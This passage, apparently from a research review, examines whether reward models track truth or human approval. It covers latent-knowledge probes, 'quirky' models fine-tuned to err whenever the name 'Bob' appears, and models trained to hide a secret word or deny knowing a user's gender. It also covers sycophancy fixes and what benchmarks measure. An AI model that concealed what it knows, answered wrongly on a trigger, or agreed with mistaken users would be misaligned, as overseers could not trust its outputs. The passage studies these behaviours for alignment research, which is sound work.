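Clymer and colleagues compared these methods with standard fine-tuning on the 15 shifts in their benchmark. A method that matched target-tuned capability on every shift would have an average differential elicitation of 48%. The table's last column gives each method's accuracy when its training and test data were of the same kind.

| Method | Average differential elicitation | Accuracy without a shift |
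|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 12% | 86% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 9% | 85% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 4% | 53% |
| Standard fine-tuning (LoRA) | 4% | 94% |
| Zero-shot policy | 0% | 55% |
| Random directions | −1% | 50% |

Standard fine-tuning was the most accurate without a shift, but the mean difference transferred better. It still achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, and its accuracy was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

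Part of the apparent gain is a return to chance. A method that guesses has a differential elicitation of

$$\frac{0.5 - Z}{T}$$

which is positive whenever the zero-shot policy does worse than guessing. On questions that request a wrong answer, $Z$ was 18.4% and $T$ was 95.2%, so guessing should give about 0.33, and random directions in fact scored 0.36. On the shift from shorter to longer preferred answers, random directions scored 0.52. Contrast-consistent search scored 0.38 and 0.60 on these two shifts, so most of its gain there required no knowledge of which answers were better. The mean difference scored 0.63 on the length shift, only 0.11 more than random directions.

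The mean difference owes nearly all of its advantage over standard fine-tuning to two shifts. One is the length shift, where fine-tuning scored 0.00. The other is sycophancy-mimicry, where the mean difference scored 0.23 and fine-tuning −0.10. On the remaining 13 shifts, the published scores of the two methods average out almost exactly even. (Over all 15, these scores average about 14.5% and 8%, slightly more than the study's headline figures.)

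On the sycophancy test, fine-tuning reached about 42% accuracy, the mean-difference method about 74%, and a similar method that reads whole layers instead of attention heads about 91%, all with the same everyday instructions and exam questions as training data. The network therefore contained information that could identify most of the correct answers, but the fine-tuned score did not use it. The second explanation for a wrong score seems to be right here, although the preferred answers in these sets often share the same words.

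The results for misconceptions were different. After training on the same data, the methods had roughly these accuracies on TruthfulQA:

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 64% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 64% |
| Mean difference | 55% |
| Random directions | 51% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 49% |

None of the methods found knowledge about misconceptions that the fine-tuned reward model had failed to use. This may be because LLaMA-30B did not represent the true answers clearly, or because the directions that separate good from bad answers to everyday instructions differ from the one that separates facts from popular myths.

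### Whose beliefs a probe finds

A probe that gives consistent answers may have found something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss under contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, a probe could call "Yes" true whenever the question has an even number of words, and "No" true otherwise. Its two probabilities would always add up to one, and one of them would always be zero, so its loss would be zero.

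The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe might be unable to count words. The probe that training finds depends on inductive bias, and in practice it tends to be the one that tracks the most prominent feature in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews to show that unsupervised methods can detect a different feature from the one intended. A network, usually Chinchilla-70B, read each review, and the methods trained probes to identify whether it was positive. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review.

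In a third experiment, Alice never gave her view of the text being classified. The prompt showed her classifying earlier texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed in general. Other unsupervised methods mostly remained accurate.

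Any of these probes may be detecting something other than a belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe in the film experiment might only detect whether the prompt uses "positive" or "negative" twice or uses each word once. Word repetition can't explain the company experiment, but a probe there could have combined the correct answer with the topic without representing Alice.

They expect the problem to persist with better methods, because networks that predict internet text probably represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Popular belief would be the most troublesome of these for a reward model, since a probe that found it would behave like the human simulator.

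In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimated a more than 95% chance that contrast-consistent search will not directly help align AI systems. They estimated a 70% chance of the same for the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

Later tests included methods that use labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

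The same study used political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from almost every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. One of these methods was a probe trained on correct labels for simple number comparisons, so correct labels on an easy task did not ensure that the probe would track truth on a harder one. The exceptions were ensembles, which combine many probes, but they did not do well on every other test.

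### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network can represent a truth that it does not report. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On questions about regional capitals, he chooses the region's largest city.

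The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The probes could learn either what is true or what the model is about to answer, because the two match on Alice's prompts. They differ on Bob's, so this is the same kind of test as a diagnostic pair.

The probes' outputs usually matched the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. The best method, a simple classifier trained on labelled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it reached an AUROC of 0.79. Probes that followed Bob's errors averaged 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

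Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the harder test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the examples, including Bob's hard ones. Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions that nobody can label, but here training on those questions made the method worse.

Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's answer. A scalar reward model's scoring head reads the final layer, so a score could reproduce raters' errors even if earlier layers represented the truth.

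These results show that training on patterned errors need not erase the truth from a network, which makes the second explanation for a wrong score plausible. But the quirky models were also trained on correct answers to the same kinds of questions whenever Alice was present. This favoured keeping a representation of the truth, and may have taught the models some of it. A reward model whose raters all share a misconception gets no correct labels on the questions it affects. The name "Bob" also marked exactly when to err, and raters' mistakes seldom come with such a clear signal.

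Researchers could adapt the experiment to reward models by planting patterned errors in preference labels and leaving out the correct versions. They would train a probe on correctly labelled examples from other subjects, then apply it to diagnostic pairs before and after reward training.

| Probe before reward training | Probe after | Reward model's choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
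| Wrong or guessing | Wrong or guessing | Falsehood | The network may not know the truth |
| Right | Right | Falsehood | The score does not use what the network represents |
| Right | Wrong or guessing | Falsehood | Reward training removed the truth or made it harder to read |

The first row is the least certain, because the network could represent the truth in a way that the probe missed. In the second, the score could still depend on either predicted approval or a surface feature.

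### Newer ways of drawing out knowledge

Most work from 2025 and 2026 on drawing out hidden knowledge concerns language models that write answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by examining the model's internal workings and by methods that used only its text.

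A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), studied models that used a fact, such as the user's gender, but denied knowing it when asked. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without examining activations. This could work on a generative judge, but not on a scalar reward model, which doesn't generate text.

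Other methods turn activations into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a network's activations. It proposes instead training a second persona inside the model, which would have direct access to the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) combines several tools for locating and testing internal features, and claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the method reports knowledge that a network lacks, because a method that looked up the right answer would succeed every time without showing anything about the network.

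### Rewards read from internal features

If a probe can read truth from a network, developers can use its output as the reward. Macijauskas tried this in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (2023). He attached truth probes to a pretrained language model and used their output to train other language models by reinforcement learning. Experiments with GPT-2 XL failed, but Vicuna models became more truthful on the target dataset without losing general ability. He used "truthful" to mean accurate on selected yes-or-no questions, which is much narrower than avoiding popular falsehoods in general.

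Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the idea to long answers from the open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their system works in three steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the language model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the retraction or correction.
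3. Further probes estimate whether this resolved the error, and reinforcement learning rewards the language model accordingly. The reward also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the language model cannot raise its reward by changing the representations that the probes read. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes.

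The complete system was 58% less likely to state falsehoods than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the language model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and kept the best. The 10-point reduction is closest to what a developer would gain by using such probes as an ordinary reward model.

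It is also unclear whether the probes detect truth or predict a judge's labels. Prasad and colleagues trained them on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could check claims by searching the web. A probe that fitted these labels perfectly would reproduce any predictable mistake Gemini made. They argue that a small probe on existing features needs less data and has fewer ways to fit its labels than a whole reward model. This should make it hard for the probe to memorise many unrelated errors, but would offer less protection against errors that follow popular belief.

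## How far changes to training move a reward model toward truth

A reward model might predict approval because its labels contain errors, or because training tends to produce a model that predicts the labeller's judgements whatever the labels are. Correcting the labels should help in either case, so the two explanations make different predictions only about errors that nobody has corrected. It therefore matters how much a developer must know about an error before a change to training can reduce it.

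### A few corrective examples

Clymer and colleagues replaced between 1% and 35% of a reward model's roughly 650 training examples with examples from the target set. On the sycophancy test with wrongly attributed poems, six target examples were enough to reverse the preference for agreement that a model had learned from everyday instructions and exam questions. On the length test, about 65 target examples did not stop the model from choosing the shorter answer.

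The rest of the training data may explain the difference. Everyday instructions and exam questions seldom contain a user's mistaken opinion, so most of the other 644 labels were irrelevant to whether to defer to one. In the length test, by contrast, about 585 labels supported the rule of choosing the shorter answer and 65 opposed it.

Because of those 65 labels, the model could still reduce its training loss by abandoning the rule. A model that always scored the shorter answer two points higher would have an average loss of 0.33, while one that fitted all 650 labels by the same margin would have a loss of 0.13. But the model could also reduce its loss by memorising the exceptions, as Clymer and colleagues suspect it did. It went through the data about five times, and its training loss fell almost to zero.

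The sycophancy result is evidence against a fixed tendency to side with the user, but only weak evidence that the model learned to favour truth. The six examples may have taught the model to prefer words that the preferred answers in that set often share. The corrections also came from the same set as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether correcting deference about poems would reduce deference about arithmetic.

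To find errors that nobody has noticed, a developer could have experts check a random sample of labels. If a hidden bias affected 1% of comparisons, checking 600 would correct about six labels. But about 1% of the unchecked labels would still be biased. Unless the developer discarded the unchecked labels, the biased ones could outnumber the corrections, as the short answers did in the length test.

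### Training where the majority is wrong

A developer with an answer key can find errors without describing them first, by looking for questions on which the most common answer is wrong. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to improve test-time reinforcement learning, in which a language model answers each question many times, here usually 32, and the most common answer earns the reward whether or not it is right. The majority comes from one model's answers rather than from human raters, but the same kind of problem arises, because rewarding the most common answer reinforces common mistakes.

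Shen and colleagues trained a second model, the rectifier, on separate mathematics questions with known answers. It is a generative verifier, which reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a short justification and gives a score from 0 to 9. Let $p$ be the score divided by 9, and let $c$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The rectifier's reward is

$$R = 1 - 2(p-c)^2$$

minus a small penalty if the justification contradicts the score. Giving a wrong solution 0 earns 1 point, and giving it 9 loses 1 point.

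Popularity and correctness agree on most solutions, so the researchers gave extra weight to solutions where the two differ. The table shows the pool of solutions for one experiment. "Majority" here means the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the responses gave it.

| Proposed solution | Number | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, correct | 1,621 | 12.5% |
| Majority answer, wrong | 440 | 37.5% |
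| Minority answer, correct | 153 | 37.5% |
| Minority answer, wrong | 1,434 | 12.5% |

A rectifier that accepted every majority answer and rejected every minority one would be right on 84% of the solutions but on only 25% of the weight. This reverses the situation in ordinary preference data, where a model scores better by predicting the raters than by tracking correctness. It also creates a new risk, because a rectifier that could recognise popular answers and always chose against them would be right on 75% of the weight. The researchers did not tell the rectifier which answers were popular, which makes this shortcut harder to learn, but a network with a feature for popular human beliefs might learn it more easily.

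Shen and colleagues froze the trained rectifier and used it to check the most common answer to each new question. If it rejected that answer, it checked the second most common, and if it rejected both, no response earned a reward. In all nine combinations of models and tests, this method gave more accurate rewards and a more accurate language model than majority voting. On one set of competition problems, for example, it raised the share of rewards that matched correctness from 74.8% to 89.2%, and the language model's accuracy from 56.1% to 59.4%. Training on the true answers gave an accuracy of 64.6%.

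In one comparison, the rectifier accepted 52% of wrong answers before training and 18% afterwards. The drop shows that training on correct labels helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weight on disagreements.

A rectifier trained on one collection of mathematics problems also worked on competition problems from another, where it raised the accuracy of the rewards from 61.5% to 89.5%. The method can therefore reduce errors that nobody identified in advance, at least in mathematics, where a verifier can rework the solution. To adapt it to human raters, a developer would collect ratings on questions with known answers and give more weight to pairs where most raters chose the wrong response. It is less certain that the resulting reward model would resist other misconceptions. The width of the Great Wall, for example, cannot be derived from the question, so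 the model's network would already have to represent it.

### Training against named biases

Developers can also create training examples in which a cue conflicts with the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist the twelve biases that their benchmark measures. They started with ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that looked plausible and contained a particular cue, such as an authoritative citation or confident wording. For cues outside the answers, such as a claim about majority opinion, they changed the surrounding text. They then had GPT-4o check that the preferred answer was still the best, and discarded the cases that failed.

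For scalar reward models, they used a loss that compares the preferred answer with all the others at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of the preferred answer, $s^-$ is the score of the original rejected answer, and $\tilde{s}_i$ are the scores of the added answers. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly score differences affect the loss. With no added answers and $\tau = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If $\tau = 1$ and the preferred answer scores two points above the original rejected answer, the loss is 0.13. Adding one answer that scores the same as the preferred answer raises the loss to 0.76, so training concentrates on the added answer, which contains the misleading cue.

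Generative judges instead learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded them for choosing the labelled answer. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, the overall flip rate was 26.9% before training, 20.7% after training on ordinary preferences and 10.8% after training with the added cues. On four general benchmarks, the judge trained with the cues was between 0.7 and 3.7 points less accurate than the one trained without them.

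The lower flip rate may partly reflect a new bias. The judge was right on 72.1% of the benchmark's original pairs and on 77.4% after the researchers added the cues. If it had only learned to ignore cues, the two figures should be about the same. Because the added answers were always wrong, it may have learned to treat a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. It would then penalise a correct answer for a genuine citation, much as some newer reward models penalise length.

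The judges were also trained and tested on the same twelve biases, so the results provide little evidence about errors that nobody has identified. A more informative experiment would leave one bias out of training and test the judge on it.

### Removing a direction from the network

Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. For each bias, they took the mean difference in final-layer activations between answers with and without the relevant feature, and scaled it to length one to get a direction $p$. They then removed the part of each new activation $h$ that lies along this direction:

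$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

This operation is called null-space projection, and $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. If the scoring head is a single linear layer with weights $w$, the corrected score is

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

Suppose an answer with a hedge scores 3.0, its activation has a component of 2 along the hedging direction, and the scoring head gives that direction a weight of −0.5. The hedge lowers the score by one point, so projecting out that direction raises the score to 4.0.

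Projection worked well for length. The four newer reward models became 2 to 19 points more accurate when the correct solution was padded, and their accuracy on short solutions hardly changed. The older DeBERTa model's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because its earlier success had come from its preference for length.

Projection reduced the average loss of accuracy due to hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. The corrected scores also depended more on whether the model could answer the question. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always preferred the direct wording of a correct answer. After projection, it did so 65% of the time on questions it judged correctly, but only 34% on those it got wrong. The model evidently contained information about its own uncertainty that the penalty for hedging had obscured.

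Results for position clearly improved in only some of the models. Removing several directions at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point.

The same method failed for sycophancy. The table gives two examples, with rates before and after projection.

| Reward model and test | Gives up a right answer to follow a mistaken user | Corrects a wrong answer to follow a user who is right |
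|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, mixed reasoning | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first row, projection reduced harmful agreement but reduced helpful agreement even more. In the second, it made both worse. Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to separate the two kinds of agreement in the final layer, but these achieved AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.77. Projection at an earlier layer might work better if reward models resemble the language models that Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues studied, where the two kinds separated in the middle layers.

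A developer can find a hedging direction without an answer key by comparing the same answers with and without hedges, but someone must first suspect that hedging matters. Finding a direction for misconceptions is harder because they have no characteristic phrase to add or remove. A developer could use known misconceptions to estimate a direction for popular belief, but most popular beliefs are true, so removing that direction might discard useful information, as removing agreement did.

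### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward. They require that a language model agree with mistaken users no more often after training than before. Among the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user yields this model.

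For a single prompt, the smallest sufficient penalty follows from the formula for how KL-penalised training reweights answers:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln \frac{\text{average of } e^{k\,r} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{k\,r} \text{ over correcting answers}}$$

The penalty is zero if this value is negative. In the earlier example of warm and curt agreement, the averages at an optimisation pressure of $k = 1$ are 1.5 and 1, so the penalty is 0.41 points. Agreement then stays at 40% instead of rising to 50%. At $k = 4$, the penalty has to be 0.68 points to keep agreement at 40%.

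The corrected reward can still favour the wrong answer. With the penalty of 0.41, warm agreement scores 0.44 and the correction scores 0, so the reward would still fail a diagnostic pair made of these two answers. The method keeps training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't reduce what was already there.

The penalty on agreement also requires someone to identify the prompts in which the user is mistaken. Shapira and colleagues measure agreement without regard to accuracy, so applying the penalty to every prompt would also discourage agreement with users who are right. If developers share a user's misconception, they will not mark the prompt, and the penalty will not apply.

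### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, is a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) trains language models with it, using no correct answers or human preferences. A model responds many times to the same true-or-false question, in a prompt that also states the user's view. In each response, it gives an answer and predicts how the answers will split across all the responses.

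A response that gives answer $a$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} + \text{prediction score}$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the share of the group that gave this answer and $\bar{y}_a$ is the geometric mean of the predictions for it. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. Six of ten responses agree with the user, four disagree, and each includes a prediction that 75% will agree. Agreement scores $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$ and disagreement scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$. All ten have the same prediction score, so training favours disagreement even though it is the minority answer.

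Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a very large group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one. They assume that each response acts like a person who wants the highest score and has private evidence drawn from what the model believes. They also assume that each answer is evidence about the others, and that honest answering can be separated from sycophancy.

In the main experiment, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers gave comparable results with much less computation.

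The proof may not explain this success. A variant called Robust Bayesian Truth Serum also makes honest reporting an equilibrium, meaning no respondent gains by being dishonest if the others are honest, but it did not reduce sycophancy. Another mechanism, Peer Truth Serum, reduced it without requiring predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy fell because rarer answers earned higher rewards. Rewarding rarity could be less useful when the common answer is right.

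This method needs the least knowledge of human error, because no rater or answer key determines the reward. However, it trains the language model that writes the answers, not a reward model. A scalar reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so it could not supply a varied group of responses, though a generative judge could. The method also trains toward what the network represents as true, which may be wrong. It could counter an unknown rater error only where the network already represents the right answer, and it would tend to reinforce any misconception absorbed in pretraining.

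## Whether standard reward-model benchmarks test truth or approval

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers labelled as better or worse. Whether a high score reflects correctness, approval or both depends on where the labels came from and on how many items are diagnostic pairs, in which raters tend to prefer the wrong answer.

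### Where the labels come from

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) counts 358 items on general chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on reasoning and 1,431 on safety. Many chat pairs come from older chatbot evaluations and were also checked by hand, while in the code pairs the chosen answer is a working program and the rejected one has a bug. Scores on the reasoning items soon approached the maximum. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues report a top accuracy of 97% in *JudgeBench* (2024) and suspect that reward models had trained on some of the same problems.

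*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) scores approval and correctness separately. One part of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. The other part has 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one language model, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. The best reward model tested, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes and chose the correct answer over an incorrect one in 69% of pairs from the second part. Because the two parts use different prompts, these figures don't show what the model does when votes and truth conflict.

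*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots. Most offer one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on these. The researchers used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and checked every mathematics item by hand. For the 475 factual questions, two language models judged each answer independently, and the researchers labelled it only if both agreed. A popular falsehood would therefore be marked correct if both models judged it true, and left out if they disagreed. This filter may remove some of the pairs that best distinguish truth from approval.

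JudgeBench draws its 350 answer pairs from exam questions, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and coding contests. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, checked them against known solutions or tests, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, their style reveals little about which is right.

Among newer benchmarks, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long answers, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests them on research reports. Checking every claim in such texts is difficult for raters and whoever supplies the labels.

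### Wrong answers in an attractive style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to including diagnostic pairs by design. It has a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts, both written in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "Hard" score uses the three in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

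One prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48 and gave 4.47 to a version that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

The best reward model in the original tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had these accuracies:

| Comparison | Accuracy |
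|---|---|
| Correct answer has the more elaborate style | 89.0% |
| Both answers have the same style | 74.7% |
| Wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 46.6% |
| Average | 70.1% |

On the mathematics problems, its Hard accuracy was only 28.4%. Another model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, showed the opposite tendency. Its accuracy was 57.5% when the correct answer was more elaborate and 69.4% when the wrong answer was. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may respond to style differently.

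Liu and colleagues assumed that the elaborate style would appeal to people, but collected no votes on these pairs. In the earlier comparison, people and reward models both favoured lists, but their preferences on length often differed. A low Hard score therefore shows that style can outweigh correctness, but not that the reward model predicts approval.

The table compares the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Label source | Domains | Wrong but attractive answers | What a high score shows |
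|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed, including hand-checked preferences and tested code | Chat, reasoning, safety | Some, in the harder chat items | Good judgement on older, mostly easier pairs |
| PPE, votes | Users of Chatbot Arena | General chat in over 121 languages | Probably, but unlabelled | Accurate prediction of approval |
| PPE, correctness | Programs and answer keys | Knowledge, science, mathematics, code, instructions | Natural errors of unknown appeal | Ability to recognise checkable answers |
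| RewardBench 2 | Language models, programs and people | Facts, instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance, ties | Some, with deliberate subtle errors | Broad accuracy, partly as language models judge it |
| RM-Bench | Tests, answer keys and people | Chat, mathematics, code, safety | Yes, by style | Resistance to style, if the Hard score is high |
| JudgeBench | Programs and answer keys | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code | Natural errors of unknown appeal | Ability to judge difficult, checkable answers |

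To count the diagnostic pairs in a benchmark, researchers need to know both which answer is correct and which one raters prefer. PPE has votes on some answers and correctness labels on others, but not both on the same answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench have no votes on their pairs, so the number of diagnostic pairs in them is unknown.

### How a few conflicts can disappear in an average

Let $c$ be the share of items on which most raters would choose a wrong answer. If the labels record correctness, a reward model that predicts approval perfectly scores $1-c$. For example, if $c = 5\%$, it scores 95%.

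Suppose a developer compares it with a reward model that tracks correctness but makes mistakes on 10% of items of every kind.

| Reward model | All 1,000 items | 950 items where truth and approval agree | 50 items where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect approval-predictor | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Correctness-tracker with limited ability | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The approval-predictor gets the higher overall score, although it fails every item where approval and correctness differ. If the labels were the raters' votes instead, its lead would grow, with a score of 100% against the correctness-tracker's 86%. The correctness-tracker would match the raters on 90% of the 950 items but only 10% of the other 50 (assuming two answers per item).

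The overall accuracy $A$ also limits how badly a model can have done on the conflicting items. If it made all its errors there, its accuracy on them would be

$$1 - \frac{1-A}{c}$$

or zero if this is negative. With $c = 5\%$, an overall score of 97% guarantees at least 40% on the conflicting items, while a score of 95% guarantees nothing.

In 2026, Fein and colleagues reported that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they found heavily penalised hedged answers, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Malik and colleagues give it an average of 84.1% and a factual accuracy of 84.6%, or about 73 errors on 475 questions. If there are 73 or fewer questions on which raters would choose a wrong answer, the model could have failed every one of those and still received the same factual accuracy score.

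Reporting accuracy on the conflicting items separately would solve this, provided there are enough of them. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent items. Fifty items give a margin of 14 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the two models in the table. A margin of 5 points requires about 385 items. To tell a model with 60% accuracy from one with 70%, a developer needs roughly 350 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the models' errors are unrelated. Ten questions about the same misconception provide less information than ten about different ones.

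At a conflict rate of 5%, a random sample would need about 7,700 items to contain 385 conflicts. Searching for likely misconceptions would take less work, but researchers would still have to confirm that raters prefer the wrong answers. One vote per item is too few for this. In a sample of 1,000 items with 50 real conflicts, if 90% of raters chose correctly on the other 950, single votes would make about 95 of those look like conflicts by chance. Taking the majority of five votes would reduce that to about 8, but it would still miss nearly a third of the items on which 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer.

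### Why checkable answers do not settle the matter

Benchmarks based on mathematics or code have reliable labels, but the correct answer is usually also the one a person would approve of. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, and where that holds, their correctness labels are also labels of expert approval.

Harder problems do not necessarily produce pairs that distinguish truth from approval. If raters cannot follow either solution, they may choose at random rather than consistently prefer the wrong one. Tan and colleagues argue that people may favour longer or more plausible answers when problems become difficult. That would create such a preference, but they did not measure whether it exists on their pairs.

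The five reward models tested in the paper scored between 59% and 64% on JudgeBench. Like the 58.8% on TruthfulQA, these scores could come from predicting approval or from tracking correctness with limited ability. Limited ability is a plausible explanation, given how language models performed as judges. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the questions itself and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The best judge in the paper, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, judged 80.9% correctly, though a generative judge can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

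These judges faced a stricter test than the reward models. Each judge saw every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as an error. A judge guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, compared with 50% for a reward model.

### Whether benchmark scores predict results after training

Even a benchmark that measured correctness well might not identify the best reward model for training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) says that reward models are commonly evaluated by their accuracy on a fixed preference dataset, but that it is still unclear how well this accuracy predicts performance. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites similar doubts about narrow datasets.

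The clearest positive result concerns best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, and the factual items were the most predictive. The high correlation is unsurprising, since the benchmark and best-of-N sampling both require picking the best answer from a small set.

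Benchmark scores were less closely linked to performance in reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, those with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all worked about equally well if they suited the language model being trained. Reward models built on a different starting model from the language model often failed to improve it, even when they had high benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

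Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They used reward models trained on only four preference datasets, and even the higher correlation could plausibly be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a version on each set with DPO, and measured success by 12,190 human votes on the resulting language models. A reward model's accuracy at predicting votes predicted this success better than its accuracy on checked answers did. For example, InternLM2-20B-Reward was right on 63% of the checked pairs and its 7-billion-parameter version on 60%, but users preferred the language model trained with the smaller reward model. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with success in the votes.

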